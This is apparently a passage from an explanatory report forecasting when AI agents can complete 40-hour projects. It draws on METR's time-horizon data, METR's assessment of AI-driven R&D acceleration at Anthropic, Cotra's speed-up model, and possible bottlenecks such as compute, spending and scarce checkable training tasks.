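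Splitting a project also requires a person or program to find any failed part and have it redone. Doing a 160-hour project whole takes two more doublings of the time horizon than doing a 40-hour project. If an agent instead does the project as four separate 40-hour parts and nothing checks them, all four must succeed. An 80 percent chance overall then requires a 94.6 percent chance on each part, which takes 2.5 more doublings on METR's typical curve. Without checks, splitting would therefore make the project feasible slightly later than doing it whole.

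METR's data can't show how agents would do on such projects, because every task in its suite is self-contained, while most work that lasts months involves other people. METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. The suite can't distinguish the two because it has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

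### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the trend could speed up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on training, computing power, staff and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

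The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

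If the whole trend in horizons sped up by the same factor, 40-hour projects would become feasible much sooner. The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time divided by each estimate of the speed-up, and again starts from April 2026.

| Speed-up | Doubling time | 40-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times, the lowest estimate across methods | 3.3 months | March 2028 |
| 1.4 times, with other companies' models included | 2.6 months | October 2027 |
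| 1.9 times, the main estimate | 1.9 months | May 2027 |
| 2.9 times, the highest estimate across methods | 1.2 months | January 2027 |

The last date is hard to believe, given that OpenAI's agents failed about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The May 2027 date is also hard to reconcile with Todd's estimate. A doubling time of 1.9 months would have taken the horizon from 16 hours in April to about 200 hours in November, but he puts it at 30 to 40 hours. His estimate covers only available models, though, and unreleased ones account for some of Anthropic's acceleration. The company had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

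More importantly, the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index may overstate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. If only easily checked work has sped up, messy work keeps its earlier pace. The messiness penalty then grows just fast enough to cancel the extra growth of the test horizon, and the date for the 40-hour project stays at May 2028.

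Outsiders can't judge most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of what the researchers had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it.

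Mother Jones also reports that one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires recusal in such cases. The offer is a reason for caution about METR's report, which readers largely have to take on trust.

Other evidence is less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This doesn't directly contradict METR, whose finding concerns training compute alone, but it makes the 80 percent attributed to AI less certain.

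Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as depending on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of overall progress. She uses a range of two to three times for the algorithmic speedup. She did not work on the study or see the redacted parts.

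Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that it rises with the square root of each, so with experiment compute unchanged, a two-to-threefold gain requires four to nine times as much effective labor. She raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain is not the whole company's. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If that speed-up is 1.4 times instead of two, the estimated labor speed-up, before any allowance for harder ideas, falls from nine times to about three.

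If faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In that case, every date in this section would be too late. However, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. That kind of speed-up doesn't require agents to finish week-long projects alone.

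### What could slow the trend

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Most of the projections above also place the 40-hour project beyond that 12-month period.

Money could limit progress. The gains of recent years came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, and Mother Jones notes that critics of the runaway scenario doubt these increases will continue. Growth could also slow for another reason. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the recent acceleration, and if much of that was a one-time gain from a new way of training, growth could return to its older rate as the gain runs out. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until January 2027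 and every seven months after that, 40-hour projects would become feasible in August 2029, about 15 months later than if the fast rate had lasted.

The scarcity of checkable training tasks would affect messy projects more directly. Companies can test millions of short programs automatically, but a person has to inspect a week-long client project. If a company trained on 100,000 attempts at such projects and had three people review each one for half an hour, the reviewing alone would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

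A company could afford that, but it would have to repeat much of the work for each new kind of project. Reliable AI judges would remove most of the cost, but the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was too lenient toward newer models to be reliable.
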